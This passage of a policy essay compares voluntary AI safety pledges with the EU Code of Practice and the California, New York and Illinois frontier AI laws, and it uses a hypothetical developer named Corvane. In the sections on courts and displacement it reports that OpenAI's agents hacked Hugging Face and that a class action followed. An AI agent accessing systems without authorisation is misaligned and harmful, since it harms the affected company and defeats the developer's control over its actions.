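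The Commission lists 21 signatories, including Amazon, Anthropic, Cohere, Google, IBM, Microsoft, Mistral AI and OpenAI. xAI signed only the safety chapter. Meta publicly refused to sign, and neither Nvidia nor any leading Chinese developer is on the list. A refusal matters less here than it did in Seoul, because the Act's duties still apply and Meta has to show that it complies in some other way.

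artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Overview of the Code of Practice* (2025) explains that those duties began on 2 August 2025, but that the Commission could not demand information, inspect models or order recalls until 2 August 2026. For models that were already on the market when the duties began, enforcement starts a year later still, according to AICEP's *General-Purpose AI Code of Practice now available* (2025), a notice from Portugal's trade agency. The Commission can fine a developer up to 3 percent of its worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher.

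The code is much more specific than any of the pledges. If Corvane, the invented developer, signed it, the company would have to define measurable risk tiers, including at least one that its model has not yet reached, and leave a safety margin in case its tests missed something. It would also have to give the EU's AI Office an unredacted copy of its framework within five business days of approving it, and explain every later change. If one of its models hacked another company, Corvane would have five days to report it, whereas the Hiroshima Code sets no deadline.

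| Subject | Seoul pledge | EU code | SB 53 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Thresholds | The company sets and publishes them | The company sets them, but must be able to measure and justify them | The company describes how it defines them |
| Stopping | It won't develop or deploy a model if it can't keep the risks below them | It proceeds only if it judges the risks acceptable | No duty to stop, but it must keep any promise to stop in its own framework |
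| Who can check | Nobody in particular | The AI Office | California's attorney general |

### California, New York and Illinois

California's SB 53 requires developers to publish a framework if they have trained a model above the law's compute threshold and had more than $500 million in revenue in the previous year. The framework must cover ten subjects, including risk thresholds, outside assessors, the security of model weights and the company's internal use of its models. Developers must also report a critical safety incident within 15 days, or within 24 hours if someone is in imminent danger.

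New York's legislature passed a tougher bill in June 2025 that would have barred large developers from deploying a model that created an unreasonable risk of critical harm. *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models*, an alert from the law firm Wiley, reports that the governor negotiated an amendment and signed it on 27 March 2026. According to MultiState's *New York Finalizes AI Safety Law After Last-Minute Negotiations (RAISE Act)* (2026), legislators replaced much of the text with California's, and the ban on deploying dangerous models disappeared, along with earlier provisions on outside audits and whistleblowers. Morrison Foerster's *New York Amends the RAISE Act to Align More Closely with California* adds that the maximum penalty for a first violation fell from $10 million to $1 million. New York kept a faster, 72-hour deadline for reporting incidents. The law takes effect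 on 1 January 2027.

Illinois brought the audits back with SB 315, which Morrison Foerster's *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI* (2026) describes as largely modelled on the other two laws, with annual outside audits as the main addition. The bill, formally the Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act*, bars the developer and auditor from having a financial interest in each other and from tying the auditor's pay to the result. The developer has 30 days to publish the audit report, with redactions. Cooley's *Illinois SB 315 signals next phase of AI regulation* (2026) presents this as a shift from trusting developers' own documents to independent verification. However, Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026) points out that the duties to publish a framework and hire an auditor only start on 1 January 2028. The firm thinks the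 three laws together amount to a de facto national standard, since developers will operate in all three states.

Bloomberg Government's *New York's RAISE Act Is the Blueprint for AI Regulation to Come* (2026) observes that the New York and California laws "don't feature radically new ideas". This is roughly what should happen when voluntary norms become law, because legislators find it easiest to require what companies already accept. A duty to withhold dangerous models was harder to accept. California's governor vetoed the bill that contained it, and New York's governor had the New York bill amended. Both states therefore legally require companies to publish a safety policy but let them decide whether to withhold a dangerous model.

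### The clauses on outside standards

All four texts refer to standards that someone else has written, and all four refer to the company's own framework:

| Text | On outside standards | On the company's own framework |
|---|---|---|
| EU code | Signatories "may be able to rely on international standards" | They will implement "the processes and measures outlined in their Framework" |
| SB 53 | The framework covers "incorporating national standards, international standards, and industry-consensus best practices" | A penalty for a developer that "fails to comply with its own frontier AI framework" |
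| RAISE Act | The same, but the developer must describe it "in detail" | The same |
| SB 315 | The same as SB 53 | The same |

SB 53 does not name the Hiroshima Code. Neither do the ten commitments in the EU code's safety chapter, or the clauses on frameworks, incidents and penalties in the New York State Senate's *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act* and the Illinois law. The closest thing to a reference is in two EU documents. Under the AI Act, officials are to take account of "international approaches" when they help to draw up codes of practice, and the European Commission's *Third Draft of the General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* says that such approaches continued to inform the drafters. The Hiroshima Code is presumably one of these, since the EU took part in writing it. But the drafters named other outside sources that they found useful, and the final safety chapter mentions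 the International Network of AI Safety Institutes and a report on securing model weights by RAND, an American research organisation.

Corvane could make the Hiroshima Code binding on itself under Californian law by writing "we follow the Hiroshima Code" in its framework. The attorney general could then, in principle, penalise it for not following the Code. In practice there would be little to enforce, because the Code would still be vague enough for Corvane's lawyers to argue that two days of outside testing satisfied its first action.

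The EU experts defined "best practice" in their code as whatever providers of the most capable models accept as best. This keeps the code up to date without new legislation. The leading developers could also lower the standard together, although the code often also sets the "state of the art" as a standard.

### When a company's own policy becomes enforceable

Suppose Corvane's framework promises that three outside teams will test whether each new model can help with biological weapons, but Corvane rushes a launch and only two do. In 2024, this would have embarrassed Corvane if it had become public. Under SB 53, the attorney general can sue Corvane for up to $1 million. An employee responsible for such risks can report the breach, and the company may not retaliate. If Corvane tells the public that all three teams took part, the false statement is a separate violation.

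California can therefore penalise a developer for breaking a promise that no law required it to make. The rule on false statements may apply more broadly, because it covers a developer's claims about how it manages catastrophic risk, wherever the developer makes them, unless they were reasonable and made in good faith. A seriously misleading answer in the OECD's questionnaire could probably break Californian law.

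The drawback is that Corvane now has a reason to promise less. Its lawyers will suggest replacing "three outside teams" with "external testing where appropriate", because a breach of the second version would be hard to prove. SB 53 allows this. Staff at the California State Assembly noted that the bill "does not prescribe any particular standards" and only requires developers to explain whether and how they manage catastrophic risks. A company that makes no firm promises is safe from the part of the law that holds developers to their promises, even if its models are more dangerous than those of a company that makes ten.

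Several rules limit this incentive. Under all three state laws, a developer that materially changes its framework must publish the new version and its reasons within 30 days, so Corvane would have to explain why the new version omits the three teams. The EU code is stricter, since it requires signatories to have state-of-the-art frameworks and to justify their tiers. The Illinois audits will help only to a limited extent, because the auditor checks compliance with the law and the framework, and a vague framework is easier to comply with. The fines are also small. For a company just above the $500 million revenue threshold, $1 million is about 0.2 percent of annual revenue. A public lawsuit from the attorney general would probably worry managers more than the fine.

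It isn't clear how much the laws have changed what companies promise. Anthropic dropped its commitments to pause in February 2026, less than two months after SB 53 made it possible to penalise a developer for breaking one. The timing fits the incentive to promise less, but Anthropic's chief executive has defended the thinking behind the change by pointing to competitors. The Future of Life Institute found that five leading developers published or updated fuller frameworks as legal deadlines approached. The laws could be having both effects, because listing ten subjects pushes companies to cover all ten, while penalising broken promises pushes them to word the riskiest ones loosely. No company has said that a law made it promise less, though companies would be unlikely to announce this.

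### Contracts and courts

A purchaser can make a voluntary norm binding on a supplier by writing it into a contract, without new legislation. If a health ministry's contract requires its AI supplier to carry out the tests described in the Hiroshima Code, a supplier that skips them has broken the contract and may not get paid. Researchers have recommended this approach to governments, but there is no well-known example of a contract that holds a frontier developer to the Hiroshima Code or the Seoul pledge.

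Procurement can also weaken safety rules. SB 53 does not apply where it "strictly conflicts" with a contract between a frontier developer and a federal body. If an American defence agency's contract barred Corvane from publishing anything about a new model, the contract would override California's requirement to publish a transparency report. Governments would have to write contracts specifically to promote safety, and an agency that needs a model quickly may want fewer safeguards instead.

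Voluntary norms can also gain legal weight through negligence suits. A plaintiff must show that the defendant failed to take reasonable care, and judges and juries often look at what others in the industry do. If most frontier developers have promised to test for hacking before release, a developer that skipped the tests would struggle to argue that they were unreasonable. CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, describes the EU code's safety chapter as a minimum standard of practice that may shape expectations worldwide. An American lawyer could cite the code as evidence of reasonable care even though it has no legal force in the United States.

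Industry practice is only evidence of reasonable care, however. In the 1932 American case *The T.J. Hooper*, two tugs lost their barges in a storm that a weather broadcast would have warned their crews about. Few tug owners supplied radios at the time, but the court still held the owners liable because an entire industry can be too slow to adopt a sensible precaution. A developer could likewise meet every pledge it has signed and still be negligent.

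American courts are more cautious about a company's internal rules. They often let juries see the rules, but many won't treat breaking an unusually strict one as negligence in itself, partly because that would punish companies for setting high standards. SB 53 creates this risk, although only the attorney general can seek the penalty.

Some legislators instead want safety policies to protect developers from liability. The Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Act*, a separate bill from SB 315, would as introduced protect a developer from liability for critical harms, such as the death or serious injury of at least 100 people. To qualify, the developer must not have caused the harm intentionally or recklessly, and must have published a safety protocol and a transparency report and followed the protocol before release. A developer with a protocol of this kind could also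 qualify by agreeing to be bound by the requirements of the EU's code. The bill would give developers a strong incentive to publish a protocol but a weak incentive to make it demanding, because following a modest protocol would protect them just as well.

The class action over the Hugging Face hack is the main pending case, although it isn't a clean test of reasonable care. Duball reports that a non-profit, Legal Advocates for Safe Science and Technology, and the law firm Gerstein Harrow filed it in San Francisco. Their main claim is under California's computer fraud statute, which covers unauthorised access, not carelessness. They also cite SB 53 to argue that OpenAI can't defend itself by saying that its agents acted on their own. Private plaintiffs can't collect SB 53's penalties, but the law expressly leaves other legal remedies intact. If the court accepts the argument, SB 53, which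 grew partly out of voluntary frameworks, will have helped people bring a claim against a developer that they couldn't bring under SB 53 itself. The pledges OpenAI signed do not appear in Duball's account of the claims.

### Whether the Joint Commitment displaced a law

According to the displacement argument, a frightening incident makes voters want the government to act and gives legislators a brief chance to pass a law. If the president and the companies hold a signing ceremony for voluntary commitments instead, officials can say they have dealt with the problem. Political pressure then fades and the bill fails, leaving the public with promises that nobody can enforce.

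The circumstances of September 2026 fit this story fairly well. OpenAI's agents had hacked Hugging Face that summer, and most Americans polled were worried about AI companies' precautions. Duball describes the Joint Commitment as a stopgap for federal legislation, which President Trump opposed and Congress was deadlocked on. House Speaker Mike Johnson said technological progress had "rendered obsolete" the legislative proposals in an earlier House task force report, and that consensus had been elusive.

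But a pledge can only displace a law that would otherwise have passed. If Congress was deadlocked and the president was opposed, there was probably no federal law to displace that autumn. The accord could more plausibly make a future law less likely, by giving its opponents an existing system to point to. Britain may be a better example of displacement, because its government has said it will put an international agreement ahead of a domestic AI law that a parliamentary committee asked for.

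The accord has not displaced the state laws either. Congress has tried before to override state AI rules, and a federal law that did so would override SB 53, but a voluntary pledge cannot. However, all three state laws let a developer meet the duty to report incidents by following a federal "law, regulation, or guidance document" that the state accepts as equivalent. Guidance need not be binding, so a federal soft-law text could in theory replace a state duty. A developer that chose this option and then ignored the guidance would break state law, so the guidance would become binding on that developer. The Joint Commitment could hardly qualify, because it sets no standard for reporting incidents.

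Supporters of pledges reply that they work faster than laws and show legislators what to require. They are right about the speed. The six companies promised to hire outside auditors by the end of December 2026, three months after they signed, while Illinois won't require audits until a year later. The accord has much looser rules on auditor independence than the Illinois law and doesn't require anyone to publish the results, but AI is developing fast enough that a year matters.

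The claim about teaching legislators holds up well for safety frameworks but badly for audits. The Illinois legislature had already passed its audit requirement when Zuckerberg drafted the accord, so the companies were promising a weaker version of what they would soon have to do anyway. Regulators could still learn a good deal from the first audits, such as how much access an auditor needs and which questions a company can't answer.

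*The Joint Commitment on Frontier AI Is an Innovative Solution* (Londono, 2026), from the libertarian Cato Institute, calls the accord "in many ways a positive step" towards a standard for self-regulation, but adds that other questions about governing frontier AI remain unanswered. Someone who expects most regulation to be clumsy will see less harm in voluntary norms replacing law, because the law might have been bad.

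Critics think the problem is the lack of law. Duball reports that Alex Pascal, who runs Harvard's Berkman Klein Center, said AI's harms could be reduced only through "robust legal liability, regulation" and changes to the race between developers. Illinois governor JB Pritzker had made a similar complaint when he signed SB 315 in July. "Congress and the president ought to be passing similar legislation", he said, according to the Daily Herald, and he blamed special interests for their failure. California's governor, Gavin Newsom, was more diplomatic. The Future of Privacy Forum's *California’s SB 53* quotes him describing the state's role as especially important "in the absence of a comprehensive federal framework".

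### What would show which effect is larger

So far, there is better evidence of voluntary norms becoming law than of them taking its place. The published safety framework began as company policy and is now in three state laws and an EU code, and legislators in two of those states recorded that the voluntary practice came first. There is no comparable record of a bill that failed because of a pledge. The comparison is a little unfair to the displacement argument, because a bill that nobody introduced leaves no public text as a law does.

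Companies meant to keep the 2023 White House commitments until regulation arrived, but Congress still hasn't passed any. Perhaps the commitments reduced the pressure to legislate. It is difficult to tell, because Congress has also failed to pass laws on many subjects for which there was no pledge.

Better evidence would come from how legislators and lobbyists use the Joint Commitment. If new bills copy its clauses on auditors and board committees, or if sponsors cite the first audits as proof that companies can afford them, that would suggest the accord is hardening into law. Committee chairs citing the accord as a reason to drop a bill, or Congress overriding the state laws and leaving only the accord, would suggest it is displacing law. Researchers could also compare the six signatories with Microsoft and Amazon, which didn't sign. If the signatories lobby harder against audit bills and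 tell legislators that the accord already covers the subject, they are using it as a substitute for law.

Illinois's audit requirement will test whether voluntary norms lead to law or take its place. It starts on 1 January 2028, a year after the companies are due to have hired auditors voluntarily. Legislators could use what those auditors learn to make the requirement more precise, or companies could argue that it should be delayed or repealed because they already have auditors.
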